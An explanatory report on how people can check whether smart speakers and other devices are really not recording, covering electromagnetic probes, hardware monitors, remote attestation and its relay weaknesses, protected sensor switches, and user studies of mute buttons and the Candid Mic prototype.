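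Ramesh and colleagues think those four devices probably mute in software. That is plausible, but the measurement doesn't prove it, because a hardware mute could cut the microphone's power or data line and leave the clock running, which would give the same probe reading. The signal is a reason to open one of the four and trace the circuit.

Audio playback can also cause false detections in TickTock, because a device's microphone and loudspeaker may share a clock. On 20 of the 27 laptops, playback alone produced the signal meant to indicate an active microphone. Six laptops from 2019 or later did better on average, but false detections could still be a problem for smart speakers, which spend much of their time playing audio.

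An "off" reading is weaker evidence than the laboratory scores suggest. To avoid false alarms, the software reports that the microphone is on only if it detects the microphone's clock signal and no other. If it detects the microphone's clock frequency along with a stray one, it reports "off". This rule makes sense for an alarm, because people ignore alarms that sound too often, but someone who wants to be sure that a microphone is off would want software that errs toward reporting "on".

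A correct "on" reading doesn't show that the device is saving audio. Ramesh and colleagues count a microphone as recording whenever it turns sound into data, even if the device then discards the data. By that definition an unmuted smart speaker records all day, so TickTock can check whether the mute button works but can't distinguish waiting for the wake word from saving a conversation. Some microphones have a low-power mode, with a slower clock, for detecting wake words. If a speaker used that mode while waiting and a faster clock afterwards, a probe might distinguish the two, but TickTock's tests didn't cover this.

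Measuring power at the wall socket is even less informative. According to the TickTock paper, a working microphone draws about half a milliamp. At around 2 volts, that is one milliwatt, or 0.05% of the power of a speaker that draws 2 watts. A household meter couldn't distinguish that from the ordinary variation in what the processor and Wi-Fi use.

### Newer detectors, and a radio that picks up the room

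*DeHiREC* (Zhou, Ji and colleagues, 2023) describes a detector for hidden voice recorders that never connect to a network. The detector picks up radiation from the part of the chip that converts sound into data. To confirm that the signal comes from a recorder, it sends radio interference that disturbs this part and checks whether the radiation changes in step. It found all 13 recorders in the test, with an overall success rate of 92% at 20 centimeters. The maximum range was half a meter, using laboratory equipment.

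The recorders produced a different pattern when recording than when on standby. That distinction is the one that matters for smart speakers, but they may not show the same difference in pattern. A speaker waiting for its wake word has to keep converting sound, which a recorder on standby can stop doing.

In *Sound of Interference*, Onishi, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2025) found that digital microphones can leak the sound they pick up. These microphones encode sound as pulses of varying density, and the harmonics of those pulses carry the same information. An eavesdropper with a standard radio receiver can recover the sound without touching the device or its software. The team demonstrated this on laptops and smart speakers.

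This attack could also serve as an unusually convincing test. If someone talks near a supposedly muted smart speaker and their voice comes out of the radio receiver, the microphone is on. A clock shared with the loudspeaker can't explain that result, though it might explain a detection by TickTock.

The absence of a radio signal would be much weaker evidence that the microphone is off. eeNews Europe's *AI attack picks up voices from MEMS microphones* quotes the chipmaker ST, which called the leak "an intrinsic behavior" of this kind of microphone but said that shielding the wire is enough to prevent it. Shielding stops strangers from listening in, but it also removes the signal that an owner could have used to check the mute button.

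An active microphone isn't always a sign of spying. According to *Eavesdropping on MEMS Microphones With a Radio*, a report on the same research, common apps such as Spotify, YouTube and Google Drive turn the microphone on under certain conditions.

Much of the other recent work aims to find devices, not to check what a known device is doing. *SpyDir* (2026) uses stray emissions to locate hidden electronics even when they aren't transmitting, but that shows only that a device has power. *To See or Not to See* (2025), a review of ways to detect and identify devices, covers three electromagnetic methods. Only DeHiREC looks for the conversion of sound, while the other two pick up emissions from memory chips and from a type of radio receiver. As of late 2026, an owner who wants to check a smart speaker's microphone this way would still have to assemble and calibrate laboratory equipment.

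### A monitor wired into the phone

In *Against the Law* (2016), Andrew "bunnie" Huang and Edward Snowden proposed putting the measuring equipment inside the device but keeping it independent of the device's own computer. Huang is a hardware engineer, and Snowden is the former intelligence contractor who leaked documents about US mass surveillance. They wanted to protect journalists in war zones, whose phones, if taken over by malware, can reveal their location even in airplane mode.

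They considered an external receiver that would light up when the phone transmitted, and rejected it. It could reliably detect only active transmissions, so malware could log the journalist's position without transmitting and send it once the journalist turned the radios back on. Nearby base stations could also set it off, and people learn to ignore an alarm that is often wrong. Traffic monitors for smart speakers have the same weaknesses.

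Huang and Snowden's design instead runs fine wires from test points on an iPhone 6's circuit board, out through the SIM card slot, to a battery case with its own processor and screen. The wires tap the lines the phone uses to control its radios. On the lines to the cellular radio, Huang and Snowden saw constant activity in normal use and none in airplane mode. The case would sound an alarm if it detected activity while the phone was supposed to be in airplane mode. To check that the wires still worked, the journalist could go somewhere safe, briefly leave airplane mode and see whether the case registered the activity.

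The monitor is meant to work even if Apple helps the attacker. Apple could issue an update that creates meaningless activity on the monitored lines, but this would cause false alarms rather than hide a real transmission. Closer inspection of the data could probably filter out that activity.

The design covered only one model of phone, and somebody had to open the phone and solder wires to it. Huang and Snowden estimated that a technician with modest soldering skills would need a day or two of practice on scrap boards. Boing Boing's *In an engineering paper, bunnie Huang and Ed Snowden describe a malware-resistant hardware Iphone privacy overlay* (2017) quotes their later plan for a proof-of-concept module that would count and log activity on the lines, using simple hardware and code that others could inspect. Filtering the data more thoroughly would have needed much more powerful hardware.

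Huang and Snowden limited their monitor to the radios that could reveal a location, though they wrote that they could extend their work to microphones. On a smart speaker, the equivalent would be a wire from the microphone's power or clock line to a separate indicator that the maker doesn't control. Monitoring the speaker's radio would be less useful because, unlike a phone in airplane mode, a speaker has legitimate reasons to transmit all day.

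### When "nothing detected" means something

Several of these tests can show that a device is doing more than it should. If a speaker repeatedly sends a burst of data after certain words but not at other times, it is reacting to those words. If its microphone clock keeps running after someone presses mute, that needs an explanation, and if a radio plays sound from the room, the mute has failed. But someone would have to decrypt the data leaving the house to confirm that it is audio.

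Outside measurements can show that a device is not recording only in narrow cases. In one such case, a probe detects the clock signal of a speaker's microphone before the speaker is muted, and the same probe in the same spot no longer detects it afterwards. The Portal Mini and the Nest Hub passed this test. A digital microphone can't convert sound without its clock, so the signal's absence is good evidence that the microphone is off for as long as the probe stays in place. The test doesn't cover a second microphone with a different clock, or an analog one.

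Blocking the speaker's internet access at the router stops it from sending recordings out of the house, provided it has no other connection. The speaker may still store what it picks up and send it when the connection returns.

*Powering for Privacy* (Do, Arora and colleagues, 2023) lists LeakyPick and similar detectors as ways to make people more aware of what their speakers send, but presents unplugging the speaker as the way to get a guarantee.

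None of these measurements can show that an unmuted speaker isn't keeping the sound it picks up. Its microphone and network connection are both supposed to be active, so the readings would look normal either way. Whether the speaker discards the sound or secretly turns it into text depends on its software, which a probe on the case can't identify.

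## Can the device prove its own state by attestation?

A smart speaker could identify its own software through attestation, in which protected hardware inside a device signs a statement of which software the device is running, and another machine checks that statement. Websites can already use attestation under FIDO, a login standard, to check the security key or phone that a user logs in with. University researchers had built most of the parts needed to attest that a microphone is off by 2018, but as of late 2026 no maker appears to offer this to people who own a smart speaker or wearable.

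### How one machine checks another's software

Attestation begins by measuring a speaker's program with a hash function, which turns a program of any size into a short number. Changing a single character of the program produces a different number. If the number matches the one for a program that experts have inspected, the two programs are almost certainly identical.

Measurement has to start before the device runs any software that an intruder could have altered. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, gives the example of a device with three layers. Code in read-only memory measures the bootloader, the program that starts the operating system, before running it. The bootloader then measures the kernel, the core of the operating system, before running it. An altered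 bootloader could give a false measurement of the kernel, but it couldn't hide its own alteration, because the read-only code has already signed the bootloader's measurement or stored it out of the bootloader's reach.

The device signs the measurements with a private key, a secret number stored in hardware that its ordinary software can't read. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't forge one. The maker issues a certificate showing that the public key belongs to a genuine device.

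An intruder could save a genuine signed reply from before the break-in and send it again. To prevent this, the checking machine first sends an unpredictable number, which the device has to include in what it signs.

Birkholz and colleagues name the parties in attestation. The last column of the table applies their terms to a guest who wants to check a host's speaker.

| Role | Job | In the guest's case |
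|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces the signed evidence | The speaker |
| Endorser | Vouches for the hardware and its key | The speaker's maker |
| Reference value provider | Publishes the measurements of approved software | The maker, or a laboratory that inspected the software |
| Verifier | Compares the evidence with the published values | The guest's phone, or a server it trusts |
| Relying party | Acts on the result | The guest's phone |

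One company can fill several of these roles. If the maker vouches for the chip, publishes the approved values and runs the verifier, the guest gets only the maker's signed assurance. An independent laboratory could act as verifier instead. Under what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, the laboratory would check the speaker's evidence and issue a signed result, which the speaker could present to each guest's phone.

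### A guest checks the mute

Suppose a guest's phone acts as the verifier. On a speaker designed for this, the check could work as follows.

1. The phone sends the speaker a long random number.
2. A small protected program on the speaker, separate from the assistant, reads whether the microphone is muted.
3. The protected hardware signs the random number, the measurements of the software and the state of the microphone.
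4. The phone checks the signature against the maker's certificate and confirms that the random number is the one it sent.
5. The phone compares the measurements with the published list and, if they match, displays "muted".

If every check passes, the guest learns that a genuine chip signed the statement after the phone sent its number, and that approved software reported the microphone as muted. An intruder who replaced that software before the speaker started couldn't produce this reply. The reply is much better evidence than a red ring, which any program can display.

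However, an attestation can be out of date. Each program is measured when it loads, so an intruder who later exploits a bug in the running program leaves its measurement unchanged. This is one reason to keep the protected program small, since it is likely to have fewer bugs. The random number shows when the hardware signed the reply, but the values inside may be much older, as Birkholz and colleagues point out. A badly designed speaker could read its mute setting at six o'clock, store it, and sign it with a fresh number at eight.

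The state can also change immediately after the reply. If the phone repeated the check every ten seconds, the speaker could still capture about 25 words of ordinary speech between replies. A better design would have the protected program keep the microphone off until somebody presses a button on the speaker. The guest could then rely on that rule in the inspected code for the rest of the evening.

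A hardware mute is simpler than attestation if the goal is only to mute the microphone. Attestation could be more useful when the microphone is on, because it could in principle show that the software discards sound until it detects the wake word, which outside measurements can't show. But the phone would have to check every program that handles sound between the microphone and the network, as well as the wake-word model and its threshold. Even a speaker that passed these checks would still sometimes activate by mistake.

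### Which speaker answered?

The maker's certificate doesn't prove which device replied. *Bootstrapping Trust in a “Trusted” Platform* (Parno, 2008) describes this problem for ordinary computers, many of which contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a cheap security chip that stores and signs measurements. The certificate proves that a key belongs to a genuine TPM, but it doesn't identify the computer that contains it. Malware on a user's computer can therefore forward the challenge to a second computer that the attacker owns. That computer runs approved software, so its reply passes the check. Parno named this a cuckoo attack, after the bird that replaces other birds' eggs with its own.

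In the guest's case, a compromised speaker on the shelf would forward the random number to an unaltered, muted speaker of the same model in the attacker's closet. The signature, number and measurements would all be correct, but they would come from the wrong speaker.

Parno located the error with a short piece of logic. Call the user's computer C, the attacker's computer M, and the chip inside M T. The user can't see which chip C contains and has to accept what the computer reports:

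CompSaysOn(C, T) → On(T, C)

Assume that a computer contains any chip it reports containing. Malware makes the user's computer report a chip that is really in another machine. The chip then seems to deserve trust, because the user's computer is physically secure, but it doesn't, because the attacker can open the machine it is in. This contradiction comes from accepting the computer's report, so a solution has to replace that report with better evidence of where the chip is.

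Disconnecting the computer from the internet isn't enough. The attacker physically possesses the TPM T and can extract its private key and copy it into the malware, which can then sign convincing replies without a connection. Extracting the key requires attacking the chip's hardware, but the TPM's designers promised protection only against software attacks.

Timing the reply doesn't work well either. Parno found that TPMs needed half a second or more to identify themselves, and a signal at the speed of light could circle the earth about four times while an average one computed a signature. Faster chips help less than one might expect. To distinguish a speaker in the room from one ten meters farther away, the phone would have to detect an extra delay of

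20 m ÷ 300,000,000 m/s ≈ 67 billionths of a second,

and a signature would have to take almost exactly the same time on every attempt.

Parno thought the most secure solution was a dedicated port wired straight to the chip, but this would need cooperation across the industry. Of the solutions makers could plausibly adopt, he preferred printing a hash of the chip's public key on the case as letters and numbers, though a barcode would work too. The guest would scan the label on the speaker with a phone, which would then accept replies only from the chip with that key.

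An intruder on the internet can't change a printed label, so this would protect against the relay as long as nobody had extracted that speaker's key. It would protect guests less well against their host, who could cover the label with one from another speaker.

A label that identifies one speaker also creates a privacy problem, because anyone who collects the speaker's replies can recognize it later. Direct anonymous attestation, a cryptographic method, avoids this by proving that a device belongs to a large group without revealing which member it is. Parno pointed out that hiding the chip's identity allows the cuckoo attack. Even an anonymous reply could help an intruder by revealing that the speaker runs old software with known bugs.

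### What a matching hash leaves out

A match shows which program is running, but not what it does. If the maker publishes only hashes, the guest learns only that the speaker is running official software. That helps detect tampering by intruders, but it doesn't reveal whether the official software itself records too much. Checking that requires the source code, someone with the time and skill to read it, and a way to compile it into a program with exactly the published hash.

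This work must be repeated after every update, and an assistant's software changes too often for that to be practical. This is another reason to put the microphone's control in a separate program that rarely changes. Common standards for publishing approved values would make the work easier, but they were outside the IETF group's charter when it wrote the 2023 architecture. IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* includes a later draft that adds detail.

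The approved program also has to actually control the microphone. A speaker may have a second microphone that the program doesn't know about, or a separate audio chip that can read the microphone without going through the main processor. Birkholz and colleagues discuss this problem for large network routers, whose parts each run their own software. Each part has to produce its own evidence, and a lead part collects it into one reply. A speaker with a separate audio chip would need the same arrangement, because a reply that covered only the main processor could be true even while the audio chip was recording.

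Protection for the signing key also varies. Birkholz and colleagues describe specialized hardware that resists laboratory attacks, but write that for a simple device like a Bluetooth speaker, the only real isolation "might be the sturdy housing of the device". That may be enough for an owner worried about network intruders, but a guest worried about the owner has less assurance, because the owner can open the housing.

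People in offices and hotels are in a similar position. *IoT Notary* (2019) notes that people in smart buildings can't control the sensors around them and that their trust in whoever runs the building "may be misplaced". Attestation would let them check the building's software, but the operator could still have installed a device that doesn't respond to attestation challenges.

### Protected lights, logs and switches

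Researchers built three systems between 2016 and 2018 that put part of a sensor's control out of reach of ordinary software. The systems relied on two features of ARM processors, the kind in most phones. TrustZone divides the processor into a normal world, which runs the operating system and apps, and a secure world, whose memory the normal world can't access. Virtualization hardware lets a small program called a hypervisor run beneath the operating system and intercept its operations. Software turns a microphone on by writing to its registers, which are fixed addresses that control the hardware, and a protected program can block or record those writes.

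Mirzamohammadi and Amiri Sani (2016), in *Viola*, used this method to tie a phone's indicators to its sensors. A developer writes a rule, such as:

microphone recording → LED blinking

Viola then checks each attempt to change the state of the microphone or the light. If a program tries to start recording while the light isn't blinking, or to stop the light during a recording, Viola blocks the change and restarts the phone. If Viola ran in the hypervisor, this protection would work even if an intruder controlled the operating system. But on the two commercial phones in the tests, it had to run in the operating system's kernel, where such an intruder could defeat it.

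A compiler generated Viola's checks, with a computer-checked proof that each check matched its rule. The proof didn't rule out an attack using two programs at once, which was possible because Viola took a moment to check a change and record it. One program would ask to turn on the microphone while the light was on, and the other would ask to turn off the light while the microphone still appeared to be off. Viola could approve both requests, leaving the microphone on with no light. A later version prevented this by handling one request at a time. Another addition prevented false alarms by keeping the light from blinking unless the sensor was on.

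An indicator light helps only while somebody is watching it. *Ditio* (Mirzamohammadi, Chen and colleagues, 2017) records sensor activity so that people can check it later. In one example, an owner wants assurance that a home assistant's microphone stays off at certain times of day. Ditio's hypervisor logs each relevant access to the microphone's registers. The secure world numbers and encrypts the log files, adds a code that reveals tampering, and passes them to the ordinary operating system for storage. A missing file leaves a gap in the numbering.

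An auditor can later check whether the microphone was on between two given times. A home assistant might be audited once a week or once a month. In a test, the audit detected that a phone's camera had been used during a period when it was supposed to be off.

Ditio can't force a device to hand over its logs. An intruder can delete them, and the auditor would know they were missing but not what they contained. Mirzamohammadi and colleagues suggest that an owner could return a device that repeatedly fails to provide its logs. The system also can't detect a hidden second device or an added microphone. It works better for owners than for guests, because owners can usually assume that nobody has tampered with their hardware.

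Ditio's numbering depended on a counter that keeps its value when the power goes off, but the counter on the researchers' development board was stuck at 31, so they had to emulate one in software.

An alternative is to log what the device sends. Mirzamohammadi and colleagues compare Ditio with TLS-Rotate and Release, a system by Wilson and colleagues that stores a device's encrypted traffic and later obtains the old keys from the device. Decrypting that traffic could show whether a suspicious burst of data contained audio, but it would miss recordings that the device hadn't yet sent.

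Lentz, Sen and colleagues (2018) built *SeCloak*, a switch that the user sets in an ordinary Android app by selecting "off" for the microphone and applying the settings. Malware could change that choice before it reaches SeCloak's protected kernel, so the kernel takes over the screen and displays the settings it received. It also turns on an LED that ordinary software cannot access, to show that the screen is genuine. Once the user confirms by pressing the Home button, the hardware blocks the operating system's access to the microphone.

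This design avoids the relay problem because the LED and the button are on the device in the user's hand. But to rely on the LED, a guest would have to know that only the protected kernel can light it, and they can't tell that by looking.

SeCloak turns all blocked hardware back on at startup, because Android could become unstable if it started while some of its hardware was blocked. To keep malware from exploiting this, SeCloak doesn't let the operating system restart the device while anything is off, although the user can still restart it with a combination of physical buttons. A speaker that copied this design would turn its microphone back on after a power cut.

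| System | Measured cost | What people have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Viola | About 13 milliwatts of extra power while recording sound on a phone; almost no loss of audio or camera performance | The hardware, the hypervisor or kernel that runs the checks, and the description of each sensor |
| Ditio | Up to 17% more power with the camera in heavy use; about 8 kB of log per minute in a microphone stress test | The hardware, its maker, the hypervisor, the secure world, the certificate authority and the server that unlocks the logs |
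| SeCloak | 1.14 microseconds for an intercepted read, up from 0.11; no visible effect on Wi-Fi transfers | The hardware, the startup software, the protected kernel and a signed list of every device on the board |

The logs need little storage. At 8 kB per minute, Ditio would produce about 11.5 MB in a day of constant heavy use, and almost nothing for a muted microphone. The software that people have to trust can also be fairly small. SeCloak's protected kernel had about 15,000 lines of code, compared with roughly 13 million in Linux. One person could read that much code, though SeCloak's developers hadn't formally proved the kernel correct.

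None of the three would work on a smart speaker without changes, except as a mute. Unless muted, the speaker keeps its microphone on, so Viola's light would blink all day and Ditio's log would show one long activation. To be useful between requests, the light or log would have to track audio uploads instead. These are much harder to detect from a few registers because the speaker also uses its network connection for music and updates.

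The most promising design for the guest would combine a protected switch that keeps the microphone off, a log that records any change, and attestation that reports the switch's state and the log to the guest's phone. The phone could then display "off since 7:00 p.m." rather than just the microphone's state at a single moment.

### What makers offer now

The closest product to Viola is probably Apple's MacBook Neo, which has a protected on-screen dot for the camera and microphone. The dot isn't attestation because it doesn't provide a signed statement to anyone else's machine.

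Some smart-home products use a form of attestation. Products certified under Matter, an industry standard that lets devices from different brands work together, carry a key and a certificate from the factory, which the app or hub that sets them up can check. The check shows that the product is what its maker claims, which helps keep counterfeits off the network, but it doesn't show whether a microphone is muted.

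On commercial devices, generally only the maker can program the hypervisor and the secure world, so SeCloak and the full version of Ditio ran on development boards, and an owner can't simply install them on a speaker. The processor is less of an obstacle. Mirzamohammadi and colleagues noted in 2017 that the Google Home already had an ARM processor of the kind that supports both features.

Makers have little commercial reason to let customers check their devices by attestation. They would have to publish the code that controls the microphone, keep the list of approved hashes current and support an app that few customers would open. The uses that Birkholz and colleagues describe suggest that demand so far has come from network operators checking laptops, websites checking login devices, and manufacturers checking that a customer's device will keep a machine-learning model secret, possibly from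 the customer. Their list isn't meant to be complete, but it doesn't include a person checking a device at home.

An independent verifier could make the idea more attractive. Few guests would read source code, but many might accept a result from a consumer organization's laboratory, just as people rely on electrical safety marks without testing the wiring. The maker would have to agree to give the laboratory access to each new version of the protected program.

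### Proofs about the server

Attestation has made more progress in data centers. Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. The user's device encrypts each request so that only servers running software listed in a public log can decrypt it, and Apple publishes that software for researchers to inspect. Google followed in November 2025 with Private AI Compute, which also uses attestation and protected hardware, at first for features on Pixel phones. Both companies say even they can't read the data.

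These systems address what happens to data after it leaves the device, which is not the guest's question. Attestation has an advantage here that it lacks in a living room, because a user's phone can encrypt a request so that only the approved server can decrypt it. A machine relaying the messages can't read the request unless somebody has extracted the key from the server's hardware. A guest's voice can't be encrypted this way, so every microphone in range can pick it up, including those in devices that haven't passed the check.

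Server attestation could have prevented some of the failures of 2019 that a mute button couldn't. If a speaker woke by mistake, recorded an argument and uploaded it, an attested server could have processed the recording and discarded it without any contractor hearing it. Customers could also have had evidence, beyond the company's word, that no transcript remained in another storage system.

The clip would still have left the house. The speaker both sends the data and checks the server, so people who suspect the speaker can't rely on it to send their words only to servers that pass the check.

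## Can a switch be built so that people can see it work?

With attestation, a person has to trust the phone that checks the speaker. Another approach is a switch whose effect anyone can see, such as one that leaves a gap in the wire that powers the microphone. Researchers have built prototypes, and people who tried the best-known one trusted it much more than an ordinary mute button. Their trust may not have been justified, partly because another, hidden microphone was picking up their voices.

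### Who presses mute, and who pulls the plug

In July 2017, Lau, Zimmerman and Schaub asked 17 people who used Amazon or Google speakers to keep a diary for a week, then interviewed them at home (*Alexa, Are You Listening?*, 2018). Eleven knew about the mute button, but only two used it, and the one who used it most wanted to stop a child from playing with the speaker. No one wrote in their diary about doing anything for privacy. Six people said the speaker had turned on by mistake, which they found funny.

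When the researchers asked participants how they would stop the speaker from listening, nine thought of unplugging it before the button. One said this felt safer "because I understand how electricity works". Even the two who used the button doubted it, and one said the only evidence that the speaker had stopped recording was that it no longer responded.

The word "mute" also confused people. Two people who discovered the button during the interview assumed it would silence the speaker's sound, as it does on a television remote. Others tried commands such as "Alexa, mute yourself". Lau told the University of Michigan School of Information that speakers at the time didn't support this, although some Google and Apple speakers have accepted a spoken mute command.

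Lau and colleagues interviewed 17 people who owned smart speakers and 17 who had considered buying one but decided against it. Eight of the non-owners weren't willing to give up privacy for convenience, and three of those eight doubted that a mute button would work as intended. Counting how often owners press mute therefore underestimates the demand for a switch that people can trust, because some people who want one never buy a speaker.

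Alorini, Wu and colleagues interviewed 16 smart speaker users in Riyadh and Jeddah in August and September 2024 for *Unplug, Mute, Avoid* (2025). One woman said she always muted her speaker when she didn't need it. A man said he would press mute if he wanted to hide something, or unplug the speaker "to make sure that it will not work". Another participant didn't trust the mute button and unplugged the speaker instead. Some kept the speaker in a bedroom or study for privacy.

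Lau and colleagues recruited people without mentioning privacy and waited to see whether it came up. Alorini and colleagues gave participants imaginary situations, such as a speaker that suddenly seems to record a private conversation, and asked how they would react, which encourages people to think of precautions. The difference between the two studies therefore doesn't show that muting has become more common, or that Saudis do it more than Americans. But in both studies, people who wanted to be certain unplugged the speaker.

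### The price of a muted speaker

Four of the people Lau and colleagues interviewed said that muting defeats the purpose of a hands-free device. If someone has to cross the room to unmute the speaker before asking it to turn on a light, using the light switch is often just as easy.

For some people, this burden is much greater. Lau and colleagues cite research by Pradhan and colleagues in which people with disabilities said that smart speakers made them more independent. Two participants turned off the microphone during sensitive conversations, and another unplugged the speaker. But a better switch on the speaker is of little use to someone who bought one because they have difficulty reaching switches.

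*PowerCut and Obfuscator* (2021) describes two devices meant to make the choice easier, and 24 households tried them. PowerCut cut the speaker's power at the outlet, while Obfuscator was a remote-controlled jammer that stopped the microphones from picking up speech. The speaker's software can't restore power that has been cut at the outlet, but the household has to wait for the speaker to restart when the power comes back on. The researchers found complicated trade-offs between privacy, usefulness and ease of use, and concluded that the look and shape of such devices also mattered.

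Several people in the 2017 interviews wanted something like a browser's incognito mode. One imagined telling Alexa not to collect any information for the next few hours. A maker could offer a version of this with a hardware mute that the processor can turn on but not off. The owner could then mute the microphone by voice but would have to unmute it by hand. Muting would no longer require walking to the device, but the owner still couldn't see how the circuit worked.

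### What people can understand by looking

In 2023, Do and colleagues proposed that microphones should offer perceptible assurance, meaning that people should be able to observe directly whether a sensor has power or can otherwise capture anything, without having to trust the manufacturer. A switch hidden inside the case doesn't meet this standard, however well it works.

In 2026, Do and colleagues made this one of three principles for what they call physically intuitive privacy. Another is direct manipulation, in which a person blocks the sensor with a simple physical action, such as putting tape over a webcam. The third is that a sensor should follow intent, coming on only when someone deliberately turns it on and going off by itself when they finish. They also want the sign of a sensor's state to be physically tied to the sensor, for example by sharing its power supply, so that it can't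 be wrong.

Tape on a webcam fails only the last part of the principle about intent, because most people who cover their webcams by hand report forgetting to put the cover back. The same research group's Smart Webcam Cover uses a film that is opaque until a current passes through it. The user presses a button to make it clear. The film turns opaque again when a separate light sensor detects that the webcam's own light has gone off. An intruder who secretly kept the camera running with its light off would record only the film. In an experiment with 20 people who already used webcam covers, participants trusted this one more than a manual cover.

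A cover works on a camera because light travels in straight lines and an opaque object stops it. People know this from experience and can check the cover by looking at it. Sound bends around objects and passes through them. A towel over the speaker or a closed door makes speech quieter, but nobody can see whether a sensitive microphone can still pick it up. One person whom Do and colleagues interviewed in 2023 suggested a cover made of "proper materials". The researchers wrote that this would be technically difficult, since sound can travel through any medium except a vacuum.

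Jamming is also hard for people to verify. Do and colleagues cite research in which jammed microphones could still pick up private conversation, depending on the type of microphone and the direction of the jamming sound. People have no way to tell whether inaudible jamming is on, and audible jamming is annoying. Another prototype, PrivacyMic, uses a circuit to filter out audible sound before it reaches the processor. That could be excellent protection, but few people could tell what the circuit filters out by looking at it.

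Power is easier to understand because people have seen appliances stop when unplugged. Do and colleagues tried to make it just as clear that a microphone is off, without making people unplug the whole speaker.

### A microphone that runs on room light

The researchers began by interviewing ten people who avoided smart speakers mainly because of privacy. They showed the participants videos of paper mock-ups of a microphone powered by the warmth of a finger, by rubbing, or by light that entered when someone opened a cover. One person wondered whether a coffee cup would set off the warmth-powered version. Rubbing would prevent such accidents, but others thought it was too much effort. The researchers chose the cover, which takes little effort and makes an open microphone look obviously different from a closed one.

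The result, Candid Mic, is a small wireless microphone in a hinged case, a little like a makeup compact. It works as follows.

1. The user presses a lever, and a spring opens the lid.
2. Room light reaches a set of photodiodes, components that turn light into electricity.
3. Metal contacts at the hinge meet and connect the photodiodes in the base to the microphone in the lid.
4. Sound moves the thin microphone and changes how much electric charge it can hold, which shifts the frequency of a small circuit.
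5. That circuit changes how the antenna reflects a radio signal from a nearby transmitter, and a receiver turns the reflection back into sound.

Reflecting a radio signal takes far less power than producing one. The microphone circuit runs on five photodiodes at 0.2 volts, and each supplies about a millionth of an amp in ordinary room light, so the total is about

5 × 0.000001 A × 0.2 V = 0.000001 W,

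or one microwatt. An ordinary microphone uses roughly a thousand times as much.

Closing Candid Mic's lid cuts off the microphone in two ways. It keeps light from the photodiodes, and it separates the contacts at the hinge, leaving a gap in the wires that the user can see. No software can close that gap. The device also has an indicator patch whose coating is magenta without power and turns clear at about half a volt, revealing green paper underneath.

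Candid Mic protects against remote attackers, including the speaker's maker or an app developer. It assumes that nobody tampers with the hardware after the owner buys it, and it doesn't protect anything people say while the lid is open. The lid also stays open until somebody closes it, just as a webcam stays uncovered until somebody puts the tape back. Do and colleagues suggest in their 2026 paper that a later version could turn itself off.

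### What 16 people believed

To test whether people trusted the design, the team recruited 16 people with privacy concerns about smart speakers, some of whom used one. Each tried both Candid Mic and an Amazon Echo Dot, and the researchers varied which came first. Participants watched a video about each device, asked it about the weather and tested its mute. They then rated how confident they were that each microphone couldn't hear them when muted and could when unmuted.

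| Belief | Candid Mic (median) | Echo Dot (median) | Individual ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| It can't hear me when muted | 5 | 2.5 | 14 rated Candid Mic higher, 1 the same, 1 lower |
| It can hear me when unmuted | 4.5 | 5 | 10 rated them the same, 6 rated Candid Mic lower |

Chance probably doesn't explain the difference in the first row. If the 15 people who rated the devices differently had been choosing at random, 14 or more would have favored Candid Mic only about once in 2,000 experiments. In interviews, many of them said the visible gap was their reason. Even a participant who said they knew very little about electronics could see that a disconnected circuit wouldn't work.

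The lower ratings in the second row fit what participants said about reliability. Some had noticed a delay or no response. One worried that the exposed contacts would rust in a damp room, and another that the microphone would end up under a newspaper and get knocked off the table.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to the Echo Dot. Participants could see how Candid Mic cut its power, but the researchers didn't tell them that Echo devices have a hardware switch inside. Do and colleagues acknowledge that this may have lowered the Echo's ratings. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of seeing a mechanism from the effect of knowing that there is one. A third test, in which people used an Echo after someone explained its circuit, would have helped. The participants also spent less than an hour in a laboratory, and an unusually large share of them had a background in computer science.

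### The microphone they didn't know about

A more basic limit is that the researchers simulated Candid Mic in the experiment. The real device worked, but only in steady light and at the right angle to its antenna, so participants couldn't have moved it freely. Instead, a hidden microphone recorded what participants said after they opened the lid. A researcher watched through a one-way mirror, fed the recording to the Alexa app, and stopped when the participant closed the lid. A hidden coin battery, rather than the photodiodes, powered the colored indicator.

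This is a standard way to test an unfinished design, and the researchers told participants about it afterwards. The experiment achieved its aim of learning how people would react to the design. But participants were rating their confidence that the assistant's microphone couldn't hear them with the lid closed, and the microphone the assistant actually used was somewhere else, where closing the lid had no physical effect on it. When the lid was closed, a person behind a mirror stopped sending participants' words to Alexa.

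The experiment thus measured people's belief, which would have been just as strong if the researcher had kept transmitting. Candid Mic's circuit should still work as its designers claim, but the experiment shows that a convincing gap in one wire can distract people from another microphone.

Some participants were suspicious. One could see that the wires were disconnected but felt that "potentially it could be deception". Another pointed out that the indicator would be misleading if it ran on a circuit unrelated to the microphone, which was the case in the experiment. Even in the real design, the indicator and the microphone draw power from separate groups of photodiodes. A green indicator therefore shows that the lid is open and there is enough light, but not directly that the microphone has power.

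Cheating would also be easy for a dishonest maker, because Candid Mic needs so little power. A small 1.5-volt battery with a capacity of 100 milliamp-hours stores

1.5 V × 0.1 A × 3,600 s = 540 joules.

A battery storing 540 joules could supply one microwatt for about 17 years if it lost no charge in other ways. In 2026, Do and colleagues raised a similar possibility, that a hidden component could store enough charge to keep the microphone running after the lid closes. They warn that makers could use visible switches as "privacy theater", a show of protection that does little to protect users.

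Seeing a broken wire proves only that one path is broken. To rule out other paths, people would need to see and recognize every part in the case. A transparent case with very few parts would help because it would leave fewer places to hide a battery.

### Hats, plugs and button-pushers

Other researchers have tried to make an ordinary speaker's mute easier to see. In *Tangible Privacy for Smart Voice Assistants*, Ahmad, Akter and colleagues (2022) showed pictures of voice assistants to 261 people in the US and asked them to imagine having a private conversation beside one in a hotel room. Each person saw one of six designs. The designs used either a physical slider or a phone app for muting, and showed the microphone's state with a light, in the app, or with a small plug that came out of its socket under a transparent cover.

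People rated the designs with a physical slider about 11 points higher on a 100-point usability scale than those with an app. They also trusted the slider designs more and felt more in control. How the assistant showed the microphone's state made no significant difference to usability or to people's sense of control. This is a little discouraging for the visible plug, although the participants never handled the device or watched the plug move.

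The preference for a slider also seems to conflict with the home trial of PowerCut and Obfuscator. According to Ahmad and colleagues, people there didn't much like physical controls and would have preferred a phone app. Both results may be right, since the survey participants were judging a picture, while the 24 households had to live with the devices and perhaps get up to use them.

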